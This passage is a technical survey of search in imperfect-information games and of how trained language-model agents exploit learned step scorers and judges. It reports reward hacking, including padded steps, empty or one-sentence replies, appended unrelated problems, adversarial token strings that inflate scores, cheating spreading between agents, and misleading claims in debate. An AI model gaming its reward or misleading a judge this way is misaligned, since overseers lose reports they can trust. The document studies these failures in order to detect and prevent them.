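A program that starts a new search in the middle of a game may also choose a strategy that its opponent can exploit. Suppose the second player in the rock-paper-scissors example assumes that the first has played 40/40/20. Every reply then earns 0, so a new search might settle on always playing rock, and a first player who anticipated this would choose paper. DeepStack avoids this problem by storing what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand under its earlier plan, then choosing a new strategy that gives the opponent no more than that with any hand. In the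 example, the limit is 0 for each of the first player's moves. Always replying with rock would give paper a value of 1, and only 40/40/20 keeps all three moves at or below 0.

### Tests in three games

In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) tested the approach in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, and two bidding games with hidden bids, goofspiel and oshi-zumo. To train the value network, they assigned random strategies to the early rounds, solved the rest of each game and recorded the values. They then ran 1,000 iterations of CFR on the early rounds, using the network to score the positions at the cut-off.

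For comparison, they also replaced the network with a constant that gave the same value for every input:

| Game | Cut-off after round | Exploitability, constant value | Exploitability, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oshi-zumo | 3 of 8 | 0.7 | below 0.01 |
| Goofspiel | 2 of 5 | 0.5 | below 0.01 |
| Leduc hold'em | 1 of 2 | 0.2 | below 0.01 |

The best networks did about as well as solving the whole game. Exploitability fell closely with the network's prediction error, and was already low well before training had minimised that error. The probabilities that came up during search looked quite different from the random ones in the training data, but the networks handled them.

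They were less accurate on public situations that were missing from training. Kovařík and colleagues left out one situation at a time and measured the largest error on it. The worst case was 0.08 in Leduc hold'em, which has 87 public situations at the cut-off, and 0.1 in oshi-zumo, which has 17. In goofspiel, which has 9, it was 2.6, large enough to make the strategy highly exploitable.

They also proved that the input cannot in general be smaller, because changing the probability of one hidden state can change the value of any other hidden state compatible with the same public information. Even with the full input, the correct values may not be unique. At exactly 40/40/20, for example, every reply is a best reply, so the function could return the values for any of them. Kovařík and colleagues found no practical harm from this, but they could not prove that the average of two correct answers,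 which a network might well learn, is always correct.

*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) still uses this approach. Its network takes as input the public state at the cut-off and the probabilities of reaching that state under the players' strategies.

### Letting the opponent choose a continuation

Brown and colleagues proposed a different fix, which keeps the value function's input small. At the cut-off, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game, and each position has a value for each strategy. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions it cannot tell apart.

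In rock-paper-scissors, the continuations could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". The values at the cut-off are then the nine payoffs in the table above, and the best mixture against an opponent who can choose any of the three is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. But the set of continuations must cover enough of the opponent's options. If the opponent can choose only "always rock" or "always paper", the search returns 80% paper and 20% scissors, which seems to guarantee a payoff of 0.4. An opponent who plays scissors reduces that payoff to −1.6, which is worse than the loss from always playing rock.

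Brown and colleagues prove that the method finds an equilibrium strategy if the opponent can choose any deterministic strategy and the values assume that the searching player follows an equilibrium strategy after the cut-off. Neither condition is practical in a large game. Their poker program, Modicum, started instead from a rough approximate equilibrium for the whole game, called a blueprint, and used between four and ten continuations. It got them in two ways:

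- For the first betting round, it repeatedly solved the early game, calculated an approximate best response to the solution and added that response to the set.
- For the second round, it used the blueprint and three altered versions of it, which leaned towards folding, calling or raising. To fold more often, for example, it multiplied the blueprint's probability of folding by 10 and rescaled the rest.

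Even a few continuations give the opponent many possible strategies, because the opponent can choose a different continuation for each set of indistinguishable positions. With ten continuations and 100 such sets, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The table shows Modicum's results against two earlier champion programs, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) won per hand, with 95% confidence intervals:

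| Version | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search, one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search, several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Searching with a single value helped, even though the theory does not support it, and using several values turned both matches into narrow wins. A separate test in a shorter form of poker measured exploitability directly after an opponent bet an amount the program had not prepared for. Search with one value per position did worse than treating the bet as one of the nearest prepared sizes, but search with 16 values came close to the result of preparing for the bet in advance.

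Modicum still used playthroughs, but only at the end of the second betting round, where it sampled games to the end with each stored continuation. When Brown and colleagues replaced these playthroughs with a small neural network, the program lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 instead of winning by 6. They accepted this because playthroughs would take more computation in longer games.

Modicum's repair needs far less computation than DeepStack's. In poker, DeepStack's kind of value function takes more than 2,000 numbers as input and returns more than 1,000, and the search may have to call it about 500 times for each position at the cut-off. Modicum's network takes 34 numbers and returns four, and needs only one call per position. Preparing Modicum took 700 core-hours, compared with more than a million for DeepStack. However, Modicum's approach first needs a reasonable strategy for the whole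 game, called a blueprint, which agents still learning from scratch do not have. Kovařík and colleagues showed that both methods fit within one theoretical framework, and warned that an imperfect blueprint and a small set of continuations could together produce a highly exploitable strategy in the worst case.

### When a position has no single value

All of these methods rely on every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game having the same value. In general-sum games, different equilibria can have different values, as the earlier notation example showed.

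The problem is worse when the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better. Suppose two agents must choose between two plans. If both choose the first, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Before this choice, agent 1 can leave and take a guaranteed 1.5. Agent 1 should leave if the agents would settle on the second plan, but stay if they would settle on the first. A third equilibrium, in which both choose at random, is worth 0.75 to each.

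A search that stops just before the agents choose a plan must assign that position a value, and 3, 1 and 0.75 are all correct equilibrium values for agent 1. A critic trained on runs of which half end in each plan would predict 2. That would be correct if a coin that both agents could see decided the plan, but it is wrong for either of the conventions the agents actually follow.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can also follow strategies from different equilibria, and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. This does not hold in the example above, where an agent following the first plan and a partner following the second both get nothing. A designer who stops play early in a general-sum game should therefore estimate the value for a particular set of policies and record which ones they were. When the partners' conventions are uncertain, it is safer to calculate a separate value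 for each likely convention than to average them. Brown and colleagues say that many of their ideas extend to general-sum games and to more than two players, but their proof covers only two-player zero-sum games.

### Exploitability as the acceptance test

For two-player zero-sum games, the right test of a truncated search is exploitability. The search can be unsafe even when its prediction errors are zero, as they were in rock-paper-scissors. Winning matches is not enough either, because an agent that always plays rock breaks even against a perfect opponent but loses every round to one that always plays paper. When the value of the game is unknown, a designer can find a best response to each player's strategy and add the two responders' average payoffs. The game's value cancels out, and half the total is the average exploitability of the two strategies.

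In small games, a program can calculate the best response exactly. Larger games need an approximation, which gives only a lower limit on how much the program under test can lose, because a better opponent might win more. Moravčík and colleagues used local best response, which works out which hands the program might hold and picks the most profitable immediate action, assuming nobody will bet again. It won between 3,302 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand from three strong poker programs of the time, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. Against DeepStack, it lost more than 350. This is encouraging, but an opponent that planned further ahead might have beaten DeepStack.

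A weaker approach is to compare several existing programs and record each one's worst match-up. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) does this for different search techniques and calls the result "a very limited approximation of exploitability". With this approach, none of the opponents has learned to beat the program being tested.

The more general method is to train an opponent for that purpose. The designer freezes the agent, including its search and value function, and trains a new opponent against it. Because the agent no longer changes, it is part of the new opponent's environment, and ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning applies. The new opponent should learn from real final payoffs. If it learned from the value function under test instead, it might overlook the positions that the function gets wrong.

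Training one opponent against the agent is rarely enough, since the run may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's strength. It helps to start several runs, some from scratch and some from a copy of the agent, and to check that the same training can find a known flaw in another agent. The strongest opponent should then play a fresh set of games, because the best score among several runs is partly luck. Suppose it wins 56% of 10,000 games in a symmetrical game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its average gain is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.01, so the agent's exploitability is probably at least 0.10. If the gain was still rising when training stopped, exploitability may be much higher.

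Games with a lot of luck need many more rounds, but value estimates can reduce that number without adding bias. DeepStack's developers used AIVAT, a technique that subtracts estimated luck from each result, much as a baseline does. It reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so they needed about 1/44 as many hands for the same precision.

The opponent should also be able to remember earlier games if the agent does. Schmid gives the example of a program that alternates between left and right from one game to the next. Over many games it appears to choose each direction half the time, but an opponent that remembers the last game can predict every move.

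Repeating the test with different settings helps locate the cause of a weakness. If more search iterations no longer reduce exploitability but a later cut-off or a better value function does, the weakness comes from the estimate at the cut-off. If none of these changes helps, the search may be leaving out actions that the opponent can use.

In cooperative and general-sum games, the corresponding test is to freeze all the agents but one, retrain that one on its own payoff, and see how much it gains. A gain shows that the agents have not reached an equilibrium. But agents can pass this test at a poor equilibrium. For example, two agents that both use notation B would pass, although they would do better if both used notation A.

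## How agents learn to exploit step scores

When agents are trained on step scores, any behaviour that the scorer overrates earns more reward and becomes more common. Training therefore becomes an unintended search for the scorer's errors, similar to the deliberate search a designer makes by training an opponent against a finished agent. A scorer that is accurate on average can still ruin training if it makes a few large errors in situations the agents can reach.

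### Errors that average out and errors that pay

Suppose a draft's true value is 0.6, and a scorer gives it 0.7 on one reading and 0.5 on the next. Such errors only add noise. But if the scorer gives 0.9 to every draft that ends with a confident summary, even though only 40% of those drafts pass, training keeps rewarding agents for adding one.

Choosing among many options turns even unbiased errors into overestimates. Suppose the proposer writes m drafts that are all worth 0.5, and the scorer's error on each one is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε. The best-scored draft is then overrated by an average of

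ε(m − 1) / (m + 1)

because the highest of m random points on a line of length 1 lies at m/(m + 1) on average. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) gives this figure, before discounting, as the upper limit for a single agent. With ε at 0.2, the overestimate is 0.07 for two drafts, 0.16 for ten and 0.196 for a hundred. The best of ten drafts scores 0.66 on average and still passes only half the time. If the errors come from the wording of the drafts, scoring the winner again gives the same wrong number, and only the tests reveal the mistake.

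Q-learning, a family of methods that learn action values instead of adjusting a policy directly, makes this kind of selection at every update. Its training target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over every action available at the next position. For a team, each combination of the agents' actions counts as one option, so the number of options grows exponentially. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, prove that if the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the overestimate for n agents with |A| actions each is at most

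σ√(2n ln |A|)

With ten actions per agent, and all combinations equally good, the figures are:

| Agents | Combinations | Average overestimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5σ | 2.1σ |
| 2 | 100 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4.4σ | 4.8σ |

A neural network that overrates one action usually overrates similar ones too, so real errors are not independent and the growth may be slower.

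In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), two equally skilled players of a zero-sum game each predicted a return of about +0.5 in most situations, although their predictions should have added up to zero. Any designer of a zero-sum game can easily make this check. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021) found that overestimation could make learning diverge in cooperative teams, and that double Q-learning, which uses one estimate to choose an action and another to value it, did not solve the problem.

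Li and colleagues average the target over combinations in which at most one agent departs from the best-scored choice, giving more weight to departures with similar effects. With five agents and ten actions each, this takes 50 evaluations, compared with 100,000 for averaging over every combination. The method needs an extra network to learn which actions are similar, and its target may be too low when the best combination really is much better than its neighbours.

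Policy-gradient methods can find the same errors, but more slowly, because they make high-scoring actions more likely at each update instead of taking a maximum over all actions.

### When extra steps earn extra reward

Developers of language models usually call a learned step scorer a process reward model. It rates each reasoning step in a solution, typically after training on steps that people or other models have labelled right or wrong. If training adds up these ratings, a needless step with a good rating raises the total reward, just as stalling did in the earlier example with raw values. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model could get very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps.

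That paper proposes two remedies. Clipping replaces a score r with min(r, η) − η, where η is a threshold. With η at 0.7, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 become 0, 0 and −0.3, so a harmless extra step adds nothing to the total. However, an excellent step adds nothing either, and a response with no steps gets the highest possible total, so clipping must be combined with a reward for the final result. The other remedy uses the difference between adjacent scores as the reward, which keeps the total bounded in much the same way as potential-based shaping.

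Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, introduced PURE, a method that replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero. In the invented example below, a model writes two planning steps and three solution steps, the second of which contains an error:

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from this step on | PURE |
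|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Solve | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Solve (error) | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Solve | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step scores strongly rewards planning even when the solution is wrong, and the model can score higher still by planning and never attempting a solution. This happened when Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on summed scores. Training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the average reached 49.3%.

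When the reward is the minimum step score, one mistaken low score determines the reward for the whole response, however good the other steps are.

### Single steps and empty replies

PURE removed the reward for padding, but the model then found ways to gain reward by writing less. In one version, it learned to put its entire answer into a single step because the baseline subtracted the average step score of other responses once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses both have a total score of 0.5. The first step of a one-step response gets 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, while the first step of a ten-step response gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline calculated per token and divided by the maximum response length, so the number of steps no longer mattered. The fix requires almost no extra computation.

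The second failure was harder to remove, and it eventually occurred in every run that used only step scores. At about update 270, step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rated each step from the text before it, so the lack of a solution afterward did not affect the score. Taking the minimum of the step scores also favored these responses, because a single harmless sentence has no weaker step to lower its score.

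Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw the same result in *Reward Under Attack* with a different scorer that also used the minimum. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, its score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 updates and its accuracy fell to zero. The model responded to every problem with only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step.

The main remedy is to mix in verified final results. Cheng and colleagues rewarded the model for correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and relied on step scores alone for the rest. Training stayed stable when they used the minimum of the step scores, but it still collapsed at update 25 when they used the sum, despite the verified results.

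The effect on accuracy is less clear. The mixed version averaged 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for verified results on every problem. Nearly all of this lead came from one competition test, where the mixed version scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages were within about a point. The stronger argument for step scores is speed, since the versions that used them needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on a standard mathematics test.

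Mixing step scores with the final result also fails if the answer checker has a flaw. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at update 365. Four updates earlier, the checker had accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct for the first time. Treating such responses as wrong did not help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

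### Making the step score depend on the result

How a designer combines the two rewards matters as much as whether both are present. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained search agents with the reward

step score + final result − 1

where both terms lie between 0 and 1. A search with a score of 0.9 earns +0.9 if the final answer is right and −0.1 if it is wrong, so a failed run can never profit from its step scores. On three question-answering tests, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 49.1% with this formula and 38.4% when training used the two rewards without adjustment.

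The formula still depends on length. An extra step can add as much as 1 in a successful run but can only subtract in a failed one. Xu and colleagues' agents did not exploit this and settled on one search per question, but longer tasks would probably need a limit on the number of steps. The formula also cannot compensate for a poor scorer. With general-purpose models as scorers, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged between 32.6% and 34.9% on seven tests, compared with 36.0% to 38.1% for agents trained only on final results.

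A stricter rule gives no step score when the final result is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to train a model that picks the better of two responses and writes a critique of both, which a second model scores. The individual results on seven benchmarks average 63.4% with the rule and 62.8% without it, although the paper prints the first average as 64.8%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a similar method for code that rewards the reasoning only if the program runs correctly. The drawback is that training no longer uses the good steps in failed runs, and on hard tasks most runs fail.

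Designers can also fade out the step scores during training. Suppose an exploit raises an agent's total step score by 0.5 and lowers its chance of passing by 0.3. If w is the weight on step scores, the exploit increases the agent's expected reward as long as 0.5w is more than 0.3, which means w is above 0.6. A designer can start with w at 1, while the agents rarely pass and need guidance, and lower it as they improve. But if the agents have already collapsed into empty replies when w falls below 0.6, every final reward is zero, and comparing playthroughs gives them nothing to learn from. Fading early avoids this, but the agents lose step-by-step feedback sooner, which does the most harm in long tasks.

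### Formulas that depend on the number of steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (*ScalePRM*, 2025) trained a scorer that judges each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They used this scorer to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several reward formulas, and the model found a different exploit for each formula.

The simplest formula gave a reward of 1 for a positive verdict from the scorer and 0 for a negative one. The model learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The verdict then applied to the appended problem, so the reward rose to 1 within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that condition, training on the verdict reached 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for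 training on the correct answers. The condition takes almost no computation to check, but it blocks only an exploit the developers had already seen.

A second formula also paid for the share of correct steps:

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here k is the number of steps marked correct, n is the total number of steps and y is the verdict. The model began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270. If such a solution contains one error and the verdict is negative, the reward is 0.379 with 19 steps and 0.390 with 39. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt at a hard problem fails in this way, and half have 19 steps and half have 39, the longer solutions get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1.

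A third formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps K, so a correct step earned 1/K. Training then credited each step with its own reward plus those of all later steps. In a ten-step solution with no errors, the first step gets a total of 1 and the last gets 0.1, whereas a correct solution written as one step gets 1 throughout. So the model learned to put everything into a single step. The scorer still tried to divide that step into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, and the model received the full reward.

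A penalty on the number of steps can counter inflation, but too large a penalty encourages the single-step solutions seen with the third formula. Rewarding steps also brought only modest gains. On three benchmarks, training on the verdict alone reached 41.1%, about the same as the third formula (41.2%) and better than the second. Another formula, which withheld credit from steps whose rating disagreed with the result, reached 44.0%, but without a step penalty it also led to ever longer solutions.

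### Testing a scorer before and during training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues apply three increasingly demanding tests to scorers from two families of open models, Skywork and Qwen. The Skywork scorers estimate the chance of success, so a solution's score is the score of its last step. The Qwen scorer detects the first error, so a solution's score is its lowest step score.

The first test used edited versions of existing solutions. Rewording them or changing their length hardly affected the scores, as it should. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by an average of 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the scores by only 0.07 and 0.20, which suggests that both scorers relied heavily on how the solution read. The paper is inconsistent about which scorer better detects a solution to the wrong question.

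For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used the scorer's gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. These strings often consisted of connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus". A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork scorer's average from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions that the search had not used. The larger Skywork scorer's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's score fell slightly. Eight solutions are too few for precise estimates, but the increase for the smaller Skywork scorer is large.

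The third test trains a model on the scores and compares the scores with real accuracy. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained model averaged 0.246, the trained model 0.641 and the reworded solutions 0.472. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the total gain, so at least that much came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that this is hardly evidence of better reasoning. The model was also very small for competition problems, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them correctly.

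Qwen's scorer held up best against the token search, but training a model against this scorer led to the single-sentence collapse. A scorer can therefore pass tests on fixed text and fail as soon as a model trains against it. The third test is the most informative, and it requires a short training run with verified results.

A scorer that works at the start of training may fail later, because the model begins to produce text unlike anything in the scorer's own training data. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed scorer with one they retrained on the model's latest outputs before each policy update. The fixed scorer became steadily less accurate, while the retrained one stayed accurate. With retraining, and with much of the scoring done in parallel, each policy update took 26% longer than training on results alone for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.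 Retraining also needs a continuing supply of reliable labels, which Wang and colleagues produced by comparing new critiques with human ones.

### What several agents add

Cheng, Rahman, Tiwari and their colleagues all trained a single agent. With several agents, the same scorer may face new kinds of pressure.

A player can steer the game towards positions that the scorer misjudges. Suppose a scorer for a zero-sum game overrates one player by 0.8 in a kind of position that comes up in one game out of 1,000. This error averages only 0.0008 per game. If that player learns to reach the position in half of all games, the average rises to 0.4, although the scorer has not changed. An accuracy test on ordinary games would not have revealed this risk.

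An opponent can expose errors in the step scores. If the scorer overrates a position in which the opponent has a winning reply, an opponent rewarded for real wins has a reason to find that reply. The resulting losses contradict the score, and retraining the scorer on them corrects it. This works only if training includes real results. If play always stops at the overrated position and both sides receive the scorer's estimate, knowing the reply doesn't increase the opponent's reward.

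Teammates have no such conflict, so they can settle on exchanges that score well and achieve nothing. Suppose the proposer can write a convincing sketch or do the work, and the checker can approve or run tests. Both receive the same step score:

| | Checker approves | Checker runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes a sketch | Score 0.9, passes 10% | Score 0.4, passes 20% |
| Proposer does the work | Score 0.7, passes 60% | Score 0.8, passes 80% |

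If the agents are rewarded only for the step score, they are in a Nash equilibrium when the proposer submits a sketch and the checker approves it. A proposer that starts doing the work lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and a checker that starts testing lowers it to 0.4. Adding the final result to the reward with weight w breaks this equilibrium once 0.7 + 0.6w is greater than 0.9 + 0.1w, which happens when w is above 0.4. With a smaller weight, neither agent gains by changing its behavior alone.

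No one seems to have directly tested whether teams of language models learn to exploit a learned step scorer when several agents train together, but several related experiments suggest that they might. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 solutions from one model and rewarded agreement among them. After 150 updates, training collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The copies of the model worked separately, but a team rewarded for agreeing would have the same incentive.

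The closest evidence with two roles comes from *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025). One language model played both a Challenger, which wrote difficult requests, and a Solver, which answered them. A learned reward model scored each complete answer, and the Challenger received a higher reward when the Solver scored lower. In some experiments, play degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the Solver often answered in Python whatever the request. To fix this, the researchers gave both roles a second score for the quality of the exchange, and they report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. However, the second score also came from a language model, so it could have weaknesses of its own. In the main comparison, which used a different reward model, the version with the second score won 40.6% of comparisons with the original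 model, and the version without it won 40.1%.

Self-play can also fail without a learned scorer. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows by argument that a challenger rewarded for questions of a certain difficulty can earn its full reward without teaching the solver anything, for example by asking it to guess a random number. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one model proposed programs and another predicted their output. Removing a filter that screened the training data by running the code led to irreversible collapse under every reward design tested. This suggests that filtering the training data can matter more than the reward.

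An exploit can also spread from one agent to another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) paired small models that had learned to cheat automated coding tests with agents that had not. The other agents, including stronger commercial models, picked up the cheating through shared code and memory. If one agent discovers a flaw in the scorer, the agents it shares memory with may therefore learn to exploit it too.

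### Watching for the gap

The basic safeguard is to plot the average step score and the verified final result on the same chart, and to stop training when they part. In this invented run, each check uses 400 tasks kept out of training:

| Update | Average step score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 61% |
| 150 | 0.74 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.83 | 55% |
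| 250 | 0.92 | 38% |

At update 150, the score is still rising but the pass rate has almost stopped, which is a reason to read some transcripts. At update 200, the pass rate is 7 points below its best. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 tasks per check, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the same drop would be weak evidence of a real decline. The designer should stop at update 200, return to the copy saved at update 100 or 150, and repair the scorer or the formula before continuing.

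Checking every 50 updates can miss a fast failure such as PURE's late collapse, which took fewer than five updates. When tests take little compute, it is better to record the final results of training episodes at every update, even if the reward does not use them. Step counts, message lengths and repetition are also worth plotting for each agent, since they changed early in several of the failures above. Because agents can learn to exploit the final check too, some of the held-out tasks should use a different check from the one in training.

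When an agent plays a zero-sum game against a copy of itself, the average result is zero however badly both copies play. The chart therefore needs results against fixed opponents and, occasionally, against an opponent trained against the current agent.

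## Step scores from a judge or overseer

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a verified final result, and many tasks don't have one. Tests can't establish whether a policy analysis is sound, and a large code change may pass its tests but still contain faults that a reviewer would need days to find. On such tasks a judge, either a person or another model, has to supply the score. The designer then has to decide which changes in the judge's opinion to reward each agent for.

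### Paying for a speech or for the verdict

Debate is the best-known way to get scores from a judge who can't check all of the work. In this method, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and the judge decides which one is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a large code change. One agent writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first agent defends the function by tracing its steps, the second disputes one of them, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library is in use. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the code.

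Suppose the judge starts with a belief of 0.5 that an answer is right. The first speaker defends the answer with a misleading claim, which raises the belief to 0.9. The second speaker exposes the claim, and the belief falls to 0.3. There are two obvious ways to pay them:

| Payment | First speaker | Second speaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the shift after each speaker's own speech | +0.4 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
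| For the change over the whole debate | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Suppose an honest opening would have raised the belief to 0.6, and the second speaker would have had no good reply. The honest opening gets a reward of 0.1 under either rule. The misleading claim therefore gets 0.3 more than the honest opening when each speech is rewarded separately, and 0.3 less when the reward is for the whole debate.

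Rewarding each speech also means the debate is no longer zero-sum. If the first speaker makes another bad claim that takes the belief from 0.3 back to 0.9, and the second speaker refutes it and returns the belief to 0.3, both earn a further 0.6. Two debaters could both collect large rewards by repeating this cycle.

Training can still use a score after every speech if each speaker receives every change in belief as a reward and maximises the total. The first speaker then gets +0.4 and −0.6, which add up to −0.2, the overall change in belief. But if training makes each agent maximise only its next reward, the misleading claim earns +0.4 again.

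Rewarding agents for the verdict corrects a misleading claim only if another agent replies to it, so a misleading claim by the last speaker goes uncorrected. If the opening claim had been true and the reply misleading, the rewards in the table would have been the same.

Immediate payment can also stop an agent from adding context to its own claims. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. An AI system knows two relevant facts. The first alone would raise the forecast to 40%, and both together would raise it to 20%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. By the paper's general formula, the first fact alone appears to improve the expected score by 0.31, and the two together by only 0.04. A system paid for this apparent improvement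 earns more by leaving out the second fact.

### Paying for a change in the predicted verdict

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed paying for shifts in a different quantity, a prediction of what the judge will eventually believe. The method trains two models, a predictor and an adversary, on yes-or-no questions:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the judge will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
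2. The adversary writes an argument to move that prediction as far as it can, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final belief.

The predictor's score at each step depends on how close its prediction was to the judge's final belief. The adversary's reward depends on how far its latest argument moved the prediction. The name comes from prediction markets. The predictor sets a price, and the adversary is like a trader who can profit by releasing news that changes it.

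The adversary has no side to defend, so it can make the misleading claim from the earlier example and then refute it. The table shows how the predictions change for a naive predictor, which simply repeats the judge's current belief, and for an accurate one:

| Stage | Judge's current belief | Naive prediction | Accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After the misleading claim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
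| After the refutation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adversary's total pay | – | 1.0 | 0 |

At first the adversary earns 0.4 for the claim and 0.6 for the refutation. Each refutation also gives the predictor evidence that such claims get refuted. Once the predictor predicts that the judge will end at 0.3, the claim doesn't change its prediction and earns nothing. By then sound arguments earn nothing either, because the prediction already accounts for them. The designer then discards the adversary and keeps the predictor.

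Hubinger proposes saving a copy of the adversary with each argument it writes, to make lies easier to expose. Later versions of the adversary could question that copy or inspect its internal workings for signs of deception.

The adversary must care only about its current step. If it maximised its total reward against the naive predictor, it would prefer the detour through 0.9, which earns 1.0, to going directly from 0.5 to 0.3, which earns 0.2. Hubinger traces a related problem to an older scheme by Katja Grace, which paid a possible liar whenever new information changed the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme was unworkable because the liar would split its information into many tiny pieces.

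Readers raised several objections in the comments on Hubinger's post:

- The judge's final belief may be wrong. If a false argument persuades people even after they have heard every reply, an accurate predictor will report the false conclusion.
- An argument might persuade the judge and also stop the judge from reading further. The refutation then never arrives, so the argument does change the final belief and earns a reward. The commenter noted that ordinary debate seems to have the same weakness.
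- Training may never settle. Suppose the judge has to estimate how many of a large number of coins landed heads, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Revealing any coin moves the estimate by 0.5. If the adversary always revealed every coin, the predictor would learn to give the true total at once and the adversary would earn nothing. It earns more if it sometimes keeps coins back, so that the predictor stays uncertain.
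- Long arguments may be too expensive. If a judge can add only two numbers at a time, two debaters can settle a long sum by repeatedly halving the part they disagree about, whereas market making needs an argument for every addition.

In reply to the third objection, Hubinger said that an adversary that holds back coins to influence the predictor's training is not short-sighted in the required sense. How to guarantee short-sightedness remained an open question, and Hubinger said it was unknown whether the proposed checks would work. In reply to the fourth, Hubinger said that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller sums. A commenter pointed out that questions outside arithmetic may have no clear order from simple to hard, so two wrong answers could support each other.

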